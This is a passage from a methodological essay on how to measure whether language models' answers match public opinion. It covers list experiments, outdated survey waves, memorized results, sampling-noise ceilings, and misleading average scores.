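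A list experiment lets people answer without revealing their opinion. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. People in the first group see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second group see the same three plus "I support the government". If people in the first group agree with 1.6 statements on average and those in the second with 2.3, the extra statement must account for the difference of 0.7, so about 70% support the government. If 90% say they support it when asked directly, 20% of the public seems to be hiding its opinion.

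This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 0.9), the margin of error for the 70% is about 11 percentage points. Asking all 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 2 points for the 90%. The method also does not protect anyone who agrees with all four statements, because a count of four reveals every answer.

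In China, list experiments have found much less support for the regime than direct questions have. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported in 2019 that support in a web survey was about 25 points lower on each of four lists than when people were asked directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found in 2024 that over 90% supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with 50% to 70% in list experiments. In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues found a much smaller gap in early 2015. They used lists to estimate support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within 10 points of the direct answers, and concluded that his popularity was largely real.

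But the method can produce a gap even when nobody lies, because people may count less carefully when a list is longer. Researchers call this artificial deflation. Suppose 80% support the leader and everyone answers honestly when asked directly. If the short list averages 1.5, the long one should average 2.3. But if one person in ten counts one statement too few on the long list, its average falls to 2.2 and the estimate of support falls to 70%. The researchers would then wrongly attribute the ten-point gap to fear.

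Researchers can test for this with a placebo list, which adds a statement that nobody has a reason to lie about. Frye's team used such lists and found signs of deflation in 2015. In experiments from 2020 to 2022, the gap for Putin was larger, but the placebo results again suggested that deflation explained part of it. The team warned against reading the results as estimates of Putin's true support. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that the gaps are typically under 10 points.

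One person in four would have to miss a statement on the longer list for deflation alone to explain a 25-point gap. That seems too many, so some people in China probably hide their opinions, but it is hard to say how many. On a question with two options, a 25-point error in the target changes a model's alignment score by up to 0.25. Subtracting 25 points from every Chinese answer would not fix this, because the experiments concern support for the regime and provide little evidence of how people answer questions on divorce or work.

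### What the model studies do about these problems

Some studies of language models depend directly on the disputed indices. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) placed several of OpenAI's GPT models on the cultural map that Inglehart and Welzel built from WVS and European data, and found them closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The broad result is plausible because the distances on the map are large, but a model's exact position among neighboring countries deserves little weight.

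Durmus and colleagues compared answers to single questions, and also gave the questions to their model in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model's answers to the Russian version remained closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. The model translated the questions itself, and native speakers on the team checked the translations. These checks guard against mistakes, but the model still wasn't given the wording that respondents had heard.

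*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of Asian public opinion, addresses some of the problems in this section. It uses Pew surveys on religion, not the WVS, from 12 countries and territories, including India, Japan, Vietnam and Indonesia, and applies Pew's weights. Pew had published the questions only in English, so the researchers hired people to translate them back into local languages. Several translators worked on some of the same questions and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers tested five models, all of which have since been superseded.

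On OpinionQA's measure, GPT-4o mini scored 0.95 on questions that didn't mention religion and 0.90 on those that did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar drop. Shankar and colleagues conclude that models represent religious views poorly. This compares topics, so it depends less than a ranking of countries would on whether countries are comparable. But on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ignores the order of the options, GPT-4o mini did about equally well on both kinds of question, and Gemini did slightly better on the religious ones.

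Prompting in local languages brought some models' answers closer to the public's. For Gemma 3 and Sri Lanka, the divergence fell from 0.47 in English to 0.32 in Sinhala, although a second measure, the Hellinger distance, barely changed (0.49 to 0.47). The improvement could mean that Sinhala text reflects Sri Lankan views, or that the wording of the new translation happened to produce closer answers. Only a test with the original Sinhala questionnaire could help show which explanation is right.

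The study handles weighting well and translation carefully, but it doesn't test measurement invariance or allow for respondents being afraid to answer honestly. Fear could affect answers to some of its questions, since people in a one-party state such as Vietnam may be careful about what they tell a stranger about religion.

### Checking a comparison for one question

Someone who wants to know whether a model is closer to one country than to another on a given question can go through these steps:

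1. Check in both data files that both countries asked the question with the same answer options. If they didn't, drop it.
2. Find both national questionnaires and have two people independently translate the question and the options into English. Pay particular attention to words such as "strongly" and to any local terms.
3. Compare the samples. Look for missing regions, apply the weights, and note whether people spoke to an interviewer in one country and answered alone in the other.
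4. Ask whether an honest answer could get someone into trouble. If so, use list experiments on that same subject to set a range, or leave the question out.
5. Look for an invariance test of the group of questions it belongs to. If nobody has done one, treat comparability as unknown.
6. Estimate how wrong each target could plausibly be, and see whether the ranking survives.

The question about confidence in the government fails the first step when comparing Egypt with New Zealand. It passes that step when comparing China with New Zealand, but the fourth step leaves a range so wide that most comparisons would be useless. "On the whole, men make better political leaders than women do" works better, because it was asked in all three countries and is less dangerous to answer. For Egypt and New Zealand, the main worry with this question is the difference in survey method, because people may adjust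 their answers to suit an interviewer.

The last step is simple arithmetic if the score uses the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a model scores 0.90 with New Zealanders on that question and 0.82 with Egyptians, and errors in the targets could plausibly shift those scores by up to 0.03 and 0.06, respectively. One score could be too high and the other too low, so the gap must be larger than 0.09 to show which public the model is closer to. Here the gap is 0.08, so the model could be closer to either.

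## Dating the data: old waves and changed opinions

The Egyptian answers in that comparison date from 2018 and the New Zealand ones from 2019. Opinions of women as political leaders change little in one year, but they may have changed a lot in the seven or eight years since then. A benchmark score measures how closely a model's answers match the ones people gave at the time, though readers usually take it to show how closely the model matches the public today.

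### How old the targets are

OpinionQA's oldest survey began on April 4, 2017, and its newest ended on July 18, 2021. Santurkar and colleagues list three surveys from 2017, four from 2018, six from 2019 and two from 2021. The median question by date is from January 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic.

Some questions refer to the present without giving a date. One from September 2019 asks whether the country's "current economic conditions" are helping or hurting white people, and another asks how much power technology companies have in "today's economy". A model given these questions in 2026 has no information about which year they refer to. Other questions have aged because the world changed. One asks how much people have heard about the idea that robots and computers might one day do most human jobs, and far fewer Americans could truthfully answer "nothing at all" now.

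The date of a World Values Survey (WVS) target depends on the country as well as the wave. Wave 7 officially ran from 2017 to 2022. The European Values Study, the older project from which the WVS grew, reports that a final update in April 2024 added Uzbekistan and India. These are some of the fieldwork years:

| Year | Countries |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Greece |
| 2018 | China, Egypt |
| 2019 | New Zealand |
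| 2020 | Iran, Netherlands |
| 2022 | United Kingdom, Uzbekistan |
| 2023 | India |

Someone who uses wave 7 to ask whether a model is closer to Greeks or to Indians is comparing Greeks surveyed before the pandemic with Indians surveyed after it.

Wave 8 of the World Values Survey started in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Greece did its interviews in spring 2025, Indonesia has also finished, and the United Kingdom and the Netherlands scheduled theirs for 2026. In July 2026, however, the download menu on the survey's *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)* page still ended with wave 7. The first country in the next European Values Study began fieldwork in December 2025, and the others were to follow during 2026, according to that study's *Survey 2026*. Its questionnaire keeps the long-running questions and adds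 new ones based on European Union policy documents. The two projects agreed in 2023 to collect their European data together.

Researchers therefore still work mostly with old data. The most ambitious recent study of global opinion, from 2025, takes its main targets from wave 7. Several 2026 papers use OpinionQA, including the studies of answer formats and of imputation described earlier.

### How far opinion moves

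Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In December 2022, 38% were more concerned, 46% felt both equally and 15% were more excited. By August 2023 the figures were 52%, 36% and 10%. With "equally" in the middle of the scale, the two sets of answers have an alignment score of 0.90. A model that matched the August answers exactly would therefore lose 0.10 if it were scored against the December answers, which were only eight months older.

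Most opinions change more slowly. The Greek research institute diaNEOsis ran the WVS in Greece in 2017 and again in 2025, when 1,200 people took part, and compared the results in *World Values Survey: Values and beliefs of Greeks in 2025* (2026). The last column of the table gives the minimum that each change could take off a model's score if the model matched the 2025 answers exactly but a researcher scored it against the 2017 answers.

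| | 2017 | 2025 | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not want homosexual neighbors | about 33% | 19% | 0.14 |
| Importance of God (average, 1 to 10) | 8.1 | 7.0 | 0.12 |
| Control over one's own life (average, 1 to 10) | 6.0 | 6.8 | 0.09 |
| Private or state ownership of business (average, 1 to 10) | 4.7 | 5.3 | 0.07 |
| How democratically Greece is governed (average, 1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.02 |
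| Very or fairly happy | about 70% | about 70% | about 0 |

For the averages, the calculation uses the fact that the Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the change in the average, because raising an average by one point requires moving answers up by at least one step per person. Dividing by the nine steps of the scale gives the loss.

The changes don't all go in the same direction, so a general correction that assumes Greeks have become more liberal since 2017 wouldn't fit these answers. Greeks became more accepting of homosexuality, and fewer now say that men should have priority when jobs are scarce. But the share who think a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl rose from 8% to 16%. Trust in the European Union rose by 25 percentage points, while trust in the army, the courts and the Church fell.

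Part of the change may come from how the survey was conducted. In 2025 some Greeks were interviewed at home and others answered through an online panel. The 2017 survey was probably face to face, since Greece isn't among the exceptions the World Values Survey lists for wave 7. People may admit to weak religious belief more readily online, which would exaggerate the fall in the importance of God. The change of mode is less likely to explain the fall in objections to homosexual neighbors, because more privacy should make it easier to admit prejudice.

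*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models with the publics of 66 countries and territories on 144 questions from wave 7. Each model predicted the percentage of people giving each answer, and the predictions were rated with OpinionQA's alignment score. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. In the ten countries with published scores for every model, the gap between the best and worst models with a plain English prompt ranged from 0.02 for Vietnam to 0.08 for Germany. Asking in the Chinese of the original WVS questionnaire instead of English raised the models' average score for China by 0.024. Several of the Greek changes are larger than all of these differences.

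But a benchmark averages over many questions, and diaNEOsis naturally wrote most about the ones that had changed. A better estimate of typical drift comes from Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* They measure the accuracy of any prediction in respondents. A prediction method is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people:

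$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

Here *G* is the method's mean squared error, summed over the answer options, and *V* is the average variance of a single person's answer. On a question that splits 60 to 40, a sample of 100 people is typically off by 4.9 percentage points, and a sample of 400 is typically off by half that.

The 2016 and 2018 waves of the General Social Survey (GSS) predicted the 2021 and 2022 results as accurately as a random sample of 75 respondents would, with a typical error of about 5.7 points on a 60/40 question. For 44 questions that a weekly American poll repeated after a median of 12 days, the earlier result was as accurate as a sample of 286 respondents, with a typical error of about 2.9 points. Not all of this error reflects changed opinion, because the earlier samples also contain chance errors and the GSS moved largely online in 2021 because of the pandemic. But on a question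 with two options, an error of 5.7 points lowers the alignment score of a model that matches current opinion exactly by 0.057. A target that is three to six years old can therefore be off by about as much as the difference between the best and worst models.

Changes in opinion since the survey may not affect the ranking of the models, because all of them are compared with the same old results. If a model has errors of its own, the outdated results also make those errors look smaller on some questions and larger on others, and much of the effect cancels out. The ranking may be wrong when some models are more up to date than others or have memorized the old results better.

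### Being current and having a good memory

Suppose a researcher asks two models what share of Greeks would not want homosexual neighbors. The first estimates present-day Greek opinion well and answers 19%. The second was trained on the published results of wave 7 and answers 33%. The first model scores 0.86 against the 2017 target, and the second scores 1. The scores are reversed against the 2025 answers.

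The old target makes the first model look worse than it is and the second, which learned the old survey's results, look better than it is. Both errors favor the second model, so they add up when someone compares the two.

Drift can also make a model appear to have a political leaning. If a researcher took the first model's 19% as its own view, the model would seem more tolerant than the Greek public, although it matches that public exactly. On university education, a model that matched the 2025 figure of 16% would seem more conservative than Greeks for the same reason.

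An assistant that tells users what the public thinks should be able to recall published surveys. Recall is a problem, though, when a score is supposed to predict how well a model will do on a survey that nobody has published yet. Keeping some waves out of fine-tuning, as Suh and colleagues did for SubPOP, doesn't rule out recall, because the base model's original training data may have included reports about those waves.

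### Testing models on polls they can't have seen

Bang and colleagues collected new polls to test models on results they could not have memorized. They gave sixteen models 961 questions from seven older survey programs, including the GSS, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Then they gave them 250 questions from 25 poll releases whose fieldwork took place between October 1 and November 6, 2026, after every model's training had ended. The models had to estimate the percentage of respondents who chose each answer, without searching the web.

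On the older surveys the models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents, and on the new polls between 7 and 49. At first sight this suggests that memory doesn't help at all. But the new polls come mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better, so the two ranges aren't comparable. Looking only at American data removes most of that difference:

| Worth in respondents | GSS | OpinionQA | New US polls |
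|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 345 | 79 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 38 | 44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 30 | 42 |
| OLMo 3 7B, a small open model | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Equal shares for every option | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Claude Fable 5.2's predictions for the GSS were as informative as answers from 345 respondents, compared with 75 for a real earlier wave of the survey, although the two figures rest on different sets of questions. It is hard to see how a model could predict a survey so much better than the same survey from a few years before, unless it had seen the results. Bang and colleagues also suspect memorization. However, the figure of 345 comes from only 21 questions, so it is imprecise.

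The evidence on OpinionQA is weaker. Fable 5.2 does better there than on the new American polls, while the two GPT models do worse. The two sets of questions also differ in difficulty, as the bottom row shows. Compared with equal shares, every model in the table does better on OpinionQA than on the new polls. Even OLMo does, though it is probably too small to have memorized many survey percentages, so memorization is unlikely to be the whole reason.

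The models ranked in nearly the same order on the older surveys as on the new polls, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Older surveys are therefore still useful for finding which model predicts surveys best. But the correlation can't be used to estimate how large a model's error will be on next year's survey, or to determine which group its default answers resemble.

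New polls aren't entirely new to a model either, since pollsters repeat questions. In the weekly American poll, Fable 5.2 was worth 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one report and 28 on those that appeared only once. Opinion on regularly repeated questions may be better known, and a model can do well on them by remembering earlier results. But among the 250 new questions, leaving out regularly repeated ones such as presidential approval lowered Fable's worth only from 49 respondents to 48.

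A model may also be out of date when the target is new, but that seems to matter less, at least over a year or two. Bang and colleagues put 29 real results from other pollsters' polls of the same week into the prompt, from which the model should have been able to learn what had changed since its training. Fable 5.2 improved only from 30 to 31 respondents. With results from the other questions in the same survey, it reached 54. Much of that gain came from closely related questions, so the model's weakness was more in judging particular questions than in missing recent news.

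Liu and colleagues asked which period a model's answers fit best. They compared models' answers with survey responses to the 75 opinion questions shared by waves 5, 6 and 7 of the WVS, which cover roughly 2005 to 2022, and found that the models were closest to wave 7. They suggest this is because the people who rate answers during training hold present-day views and because the internet has more text from recent years. Memorization of published results is a less obvious explanation, because the results of the older waves had been public for longer.

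The way they chose countries weakens this finding. They kept only countries where, in wave 7, the model's score was within 0.02 of the score of the average human answers worldwide. Since models usually fell short of that average, the rule mostly picked countries that a model happened to match well in wave 7. For GPT-5, it left six countries, including Japan, Argentina and Uruguay. This selection alone would produce some decline in earlier waves. Choosing the countries using half the questions and comparing the waves using the other half would be a fairer test.

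### What to do about an old wave

The obvious remedy is to use newer data, but collecting it is expensive. The Policy Institute at King's, in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, reports a £1 million grant for the next WVS survey in the United Kingdom alone. Published polls cost almost nothing by comparison, but they cover fewer countries and give less detail. Of Bang and colleagues' 250 new questions, 149 are from the United States, and only 113 have results by party. Scores based on new data also can't be compared directly with earlier scores, so researchers have to retest older models before comparing them with newer ones.

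Even recent survey results can end up in a model's training data. diaNEOsis put a summary of the Greek results online in July 2025, and the Claude models in Bang and colleagues' study have a self-reported training cutoff of June 2026, so they may have been trained on the 2025 answers. The next generation of models could likewise be trained on the autumn 2026 polls.

**Keeping only stable questions** is cheaper but leaves few to use. Liu and colleagues had 144 suitable questions in wave 7, of which 75 also appeared in waves 5 and 6. Going back one more wave would have left 48, before checking whether anyone's answers had changed. That check would then remove the topics on which public opinion is changing, which are often the ones people most want to test. Stable answers can also be misleading. Greeks placed themselves on the left-right scale in 2025 much as they had in 2017, but the share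 who declined to answer rose from 1.2% to 11.2%.

Someone with two waves can **estimate the trend**. If a share was $p_1$ in year $t_1$ and $p_2$ in year $t_2$, a straight line gives

$$p(t) = p_1 + \frac{t - t_1}{t_2 - t_1}\,(p_2 - p_1)$$

This gives an estimate of about 28% for the share of Greeks who would not want homosexual neighbors in 2020. Once wave 8 is available, such estimates could put countries surveyed in different years on a common date. They require the same question wording and, ideally, the same survey mode in both waves. Extending the line into the future is much riskier. Concern about AI rose by 14 points in eight months, and a straight line would have put it at about 73% in August 2024, but Pew found 51%.

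Language models can help a little with this. Bang and colleagues gave six models the earlier result of a weekly poll question, with its date, and asked them to predict the next one. The models changed the old figures by about one percentage point on average. Only Fable 5.2 clearly improved on repeating the old result. Its estimates were about as accurate as a poll of 390 respondents, compared with 286 for the old result. These estimates might help a pollster decide what to ask again, but using them as a target for grading models would be circular, as it would be with the imputed answers discussed earlier.

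The easiest option is to **state the date in the prompt**, for example by asking what Greeks said in 2017. A model that knows how opinion has changed is then no longer marked down for reflecting current opinion. But this also encourages the model to recall published results, which makes the memory problem worse. It also changes what the test measures, because asking an assistant to answer as a Greek in 2017 doesn't reveal its own default leanings.

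Before relying on a date in the prompt, a researcher should check that it changes the model's answers. The researcher can ask the model the same question for 2017 and for 2025, and the difference between its answers should resemble the real change. If the model gives 25% for both years on the question about homosexual neighbors, the date has had no effect.

Polls conducted after the models were trained are the best choice for ranking models by how well they predict surveys, though the old datasets appear to give nearly the same order. Dates matter more in studies of default leanings, which should report the fieldwork date beside each score, leave out questions that contain words like "current" or "today", and use two waves wherever two exist. Greece already has waves from 2017 and 2025. If a model's answers are closer to Greeks' answers than to another public's in the 2025 data but not in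 the 2017 data, the result depends on the year.

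## Putting an error margin on the target

In a 2025 survey of 1,200 people, 19% of Greeks said they would not want homosexual neighbors. Even in a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. A model that gave the exact share among all Greeks would usually differ a little from the survey and lose some of its score to chance error in the sample.

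The noise ceiling is the best score a model could be expected to get, given this random error. A score of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the ceiling is 0.96 or 0.999.

### One item, with 5,119 people and with 100

Pew's question about the pace of AI shows how much the ceiling depends on sample size. Of the 5,854 panelists Pew invited, 5,119 took the survey between February 17 and 23, 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026, *Methodology*). Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly, 23% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly.

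Suppose a model gives exactly the true shares for the whole population. Its expected distance from the survey's distribution is roughly

$$E[\mathcal{WD}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} \sqrt{\frac{F_j(1-F_j)}{n}}$$

where $F_j$ is the running total after option *j* and *n* is the effective sample size. Each term in the sum is the standard error of one running total. The factor in front, about 0.8, converts a standard error into the average size of the error. Dividing the distance by *N* − 1 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the noise ceiling.

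The second column below is for a group of 100 people. It assumes that they have the same opinions as the public and that weighting reduces precision by the same proportion as in the full sample.

| | All respondents | A group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People who took a side | about 4,300 | 84 |
| Effective sample size | about 3,150 | 62 |
| Margin of error for "too quickly" | 1.5 points | 11 points |
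| Expected distance | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.996 | 0.97 |

The ceiling for the whole public is close enough to 1 to ignore. But a perfect model would score an average of 0.03 below 1 for the group of 100, which is about equal to the full range of ada's scores across the five ideological groups in the 2023 results.

Weighting can reduce precision by more than this in real groups. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives a margin of 4.7 points for 880 Hispanic adults and 8.5 points for 230 Asian adults. Those margins imply effective sample sizes of about 435 and 133, so weighting shrinks the effective sample by 40% to 50%.

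Chance error also makes good and bad models look more alike. In the group of 100, the figure for "too quickly" has a standard error of 5.5 points. A perfect model would miss it by 4.4 points on average. A model with a true error of 10 points would miss by about 10.2 on average, because chance error sometimes makes it look better and sometimes worse. So the average measured gap between the two models is less than 6 points instead of 10.

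Subtracting 4.4 points from both errors doesn't fix this, because the second model would then seem to be 5.8 points off instead of 10. Squared errors are easier to correct because the model's and the sample's add up on average. The second model's expected squared error is 10² + 5.5², or about 130, and subtracting the sample's 30 leaves the model's own 100.

### Estimating the ceiling from the respondents

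A researcher who has the respondent files can estimate the ceiling directly, for example by dividing the respondents at random into two halves, computing the weighted distribution in each, and measuring the distance between them. Averaging the distance over many random splits gives a stable figure. Because each half has fewer people and both contain error, the halves are about twice as far apart as the full sample is from the public, so the researcher has to divide the distance by two before calculating the ceiling. In the group of 100, the halves would be about 0.12 apart, which would give a ceiling of 0.94 without this correction and 0.97 with it.

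The other way is the bootstrap. The researcher draws 100 people at random from the 100 in the group, putting each one back before the next draw, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then measures the distance between the new sample's distribution and the original, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The average distance estimates how far the original sample is from the public, and it doesn't need to be halved. Suh and colleagues also redrew the human sample to get their limit for SubPOP. In small groups, the bootstrap underestimates the error for rare answers. If none of the 100 people said "too slowly", no redrawn sample will contain that answer either.

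The same procedure can test whether one model is really ahead of another. The researcher scores both models against each redrawn sample and checks how often their order changes. Each draw should keep all of a person's answers together, because someone who is unusually worried about AI affects the results of several questions at once.

### Chance differences between societies

Chance error is a bigger problem when a study divides its respondents among many countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared four language models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The respondents had rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party, on a scale of appropriateness from −2.5 to 2.5. The average for one scenario in one society was typically based on only 54 ratings.

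For each scenario, the researchers correlated a model's estimates with the survey averages across societies, to see whether the model knew where people found the behavior more acceptable. To find the ceiling for this correlation, they split each society's respondents in half and correlated the two sets of averages. They then used the Spearman-Brown formula to adjust for the smaller samples:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\, r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

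If the halves correlate at 0.68, for example, the full samples have a reliability of 0.81. The square root of that, 0.90, is the highest correlation we could expect from a model that predicted every society's true average exactly. Eriksson and colleagues found an average ceiling of 0.90, so about a fifth of the variance between societies was sampling noise.

GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far below the ceiling, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' repeated answers raised these only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models also made societies look too similar, with a spread that was 43% to 49% of the survey's. Chance errors in the survey make societies look more different than they are, and correcting the survey's spread for this raised the models' share to between 47% and 54%.

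The choice of scenarios also adds uncertainty. When the team resampled individual scenarios, the 95% interval around GPT-5's 49% ran from 42% to 57%. But the 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviors with 10 situations, and scenarios about the same behavior are related. When the team resampled whole behaviors instead, the interval widened, running from 38% to 62%.

Splitting a sample can't detect an error that both halves share. On average, 70% of the respondents in each society were students, and the study used no weights. If students differ from other people, the two halves can agree closely while both misrepresent the country. The researchers also checked for this problem in two other ways. Asking GPT-5 about students specifically hardly improved its correlation with students' answers (0.30 instead of 0.28). On three values that nationally representative surveys also measure, the societies' averages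 correlated with those surveys at 0.73 to 0.85. The samples therefore capture much of the difference between countries, but the ceiling of 0.90 reflects only how well they measure the views of the kind of people who took part.

### How many people a model is worth

A sample size can also express how accurate a model is, as in Bang and colleagues' measure. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, developed a different version of this idea for people who use models to simulate respondents. A model can produce 10,000 simulated answers cheaply, and the usual formula would then give a tiny margin of error, even if the model is wrong about the public. Their method finds how many simulated answers someone can use before the result looks more certain than it is:

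1. Collect questions with known human results and have the model simulate many answers to each.
2. Treat the first *k* simulated answers to each question as a sample of *k* people, and compute a slightly widened confidence interval.
3. Count how often the interval misses the human result.
4. Choose the largest *k* for which the share of misses stays below a limit, both at that *k* and at every smaller one.

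For 95% intervals, the limit is 2.5% instead of 5%, because the human results are samples too. When an interval lies entirely above the true share, the human sample's result may by chance be high enough to fall inside it. The count can therefore leave out up to about half of the real misses.

In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the true share is 40%, but the model's simulated people say yes 60% of the time. With six or fewer simulated answers, the interval is too wide to be useful. With about 18 or more, it is so narrow that it excludes the true 40%. They also prove a result for questions with two options. If a model worked by picking one person from a fixed group of real people and giving that person's answer, the method would recover roughly the number of people in the group.

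Applying Bang and colleagues' formula to this one question makes the model worth 0.24/0.04 = 6 respondents. The two methods can produce quite different numbers because one uses the average squared error and the other uses how often intervals miss, so their figures are not comparable.

An experiment by the polling company Verasight supports the warning about large simulated samples. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, and the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but we would expect such a small drop if most of the error comes from the model rather than from chance.

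Expressing accuracy as a number of respondents also shows when a target is too small to evaluate a good model. Suppose a model predicts a group's views as accurately as Claude Fable 5.2 predicted new American polls, where its accuracy was equivalent to 54 respondents. If the target has an effective sample size of 62, its chance error is nearly as large as the model's own error. Unless the researcher subtracts the target's chance error, the model's accuracy will seem equivalent to only 1/(1/54 + 1/62), or about 29 respondents.

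### Errors that a larger sample doesn't reduce

Surveying four times as many people halves chance error but leaves errors from wording, interview mode, missing answers and nonresponse unchanged. Neither splitting the sample nor bootstrapping it can reveal those errors, so estimating their size requires other evidence.

The table gives error ranges for the 75% who said AI was advancing too quickly. The range for nonresponse assumes that people on one side were 1.08 times as likely to answer as people on the other, about the size of the 2020 polling error. The range for wording uses the median difference in the General Social Survey (GSS) spending questions (4 points), and the range for mode uses the median difference between telephone and web answers in Pew's comparison (5 points).

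| Source of error | All respondents | A group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73–77% | 64–86% |
| Nonresponse | 73–76% | 73–76% |
| Another wording | 71–79% | 71–79% |
| Telephone instead of web | 70–80% | 70–80% |
| These four combined | 68–82% | 62–88% |
| The same, if the 16% who were not sure had to take a side | 57–85% | 52–90% |

The four errors probably don't all point in the same direction, so the fifth row combines them as independent errors:

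$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 4^2 + 5^2} \approx 6.7 \text{ points}$$

The last row adds the bounds for missing answers. At the lower end, none of the people who were not sure would say "too quickly", which gives 0.84 × 68% = 57%. At the upper end, all of them would.

These are plausible ranges, not 95% intervals, because only the first row is one and the wording and mode rows use typical differences on other questions. An unlucky wording could put the answer outside the range. The table describes opinion in February 2026, so using it for a later date would require another row for changes in opinion.

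Surveying 20,000 people would reduce the combined error for the whole public only from 6.7 to 6.6 points. For the group of 100, surveying 400 people instead would reduce it from about 12.6 to 8.5 points. It therefore makes sense to spend money on more respondents for small groups, but on testing a second wording for the whole public.

Most Americans who have a view think AI is moving too fast, whichever value in the range is correct. But the range may be too wide to show which of two models is closer to public opinion. If one model predicts 70% and another 80%, either could be closer.

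### Closest to the group with the most even answers

A model can also seem close to a group for reasons unrelated to the group's opinions, even when the human data contain almost no chance error. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the government survey that Pew uses for its weights. The questions covered facts such as sex, health insurance and employment, and about 3.2 million people had answered them.

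The models tended to favor whichever answer was labeled A. To remove this effect, the researchers showed the options in many orders and averaged the results. The base models then gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. The answers of models with further training varied more from question to question, but they were still closer to equal probabilities than to the census data. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it was closer to the census data than to equal probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions.

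Such a model will seem closest to the group whose answers are spread most evenly across the options. The table gives OpinionQA's alignment score for two invented groups and two models that have no information about either group.

| | Group that answers 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | Group that answers 60%, 25%, 10%, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Model with equal probability for every option | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Model with everything on the first option | 0.55 | 0.80 |

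Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the American Trends Panel questions behind OpinionQA and in GlobalOpinionQA's data. This pattern offers a simpler explanation for some of the 2023 results. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Those groups' answers were also the most evenly spread across the options in the comparisons by income, ideology and religion. The models seemed to represent people over 65 and widowed people poorly, and those groups' answers were the least evenly spread in the comparisons by age and marital status.

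The newest models in the study are from 2024, and Bang and colleagues' results show that current models do much better than equal shares when asked to predict a survey. But researchers studying a model's own leanings don't ask it for a prediction. A model that puts nearly all its weight on one option also produces the opposite illusion, as the second row shows.

A simple check is to score the uniform guess against each group too, and to report where the model falls between that score and the ceiling:

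$$\frac{S_{\text{model}} - S_{\text{uniform}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{uniform}}}$$

A model that gives every option equal probability then scores 0 for both groups. The result is unstable for a group like the first, where the uniform guess already scores 0.95, so small errors in the data change the ratio a lot. It also doesn't remove the illusion in the second row, so it helps to also score a model that always picks the same option.

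### Right on every question, wrong about the people

Suppose half of a population supports stricter gun laws and half supports legal abortion. If mostly the same people support both, 45% of the population might hold both views, but if the two opinions are unrelated, 25% will. A model that matches the 50% on each question would get a perfect score on a benchmark that averages over questions, even if it got the share of people who hold both views wrong.

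In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measured this on 143 questions adapted from wave 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS). Four small models answered the whole questionnaire many times, and each session counted as one respondent. Libovický then made tables of the correlations between every pair of questions, for people and for models. The self-correlation distance is the overall difference between two such tables.

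A Mistral model that reasoned before answering matched Americans' average answers well, with a mean squared difference of 0.022, within the range between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). But its self-correlation distance, which measures how far the correlations between its answers were from the human pattern, was 1.62. The distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). The model's answers were too strongly correlated, with an overall correlation strength of 2.80 compared with about 1.66 for people. A Llama model with the same setup matched the averages less well (0.059) but was closer to the human pattern of correlations (1.29).

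Chance may account for some of this. Libovický recommends dozens of sessions, and with 50 sessions, two unrelated answers would typically show a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative. With the 2,596 Americans in the survey, the figure would be 0.02. But chance is unlikely to be the main reason, because another Llama setup had an overall strength of only 0.90, well below the human figure. All four models are small and out of date, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems, but the study shows that a good average score can hide this kind of error.

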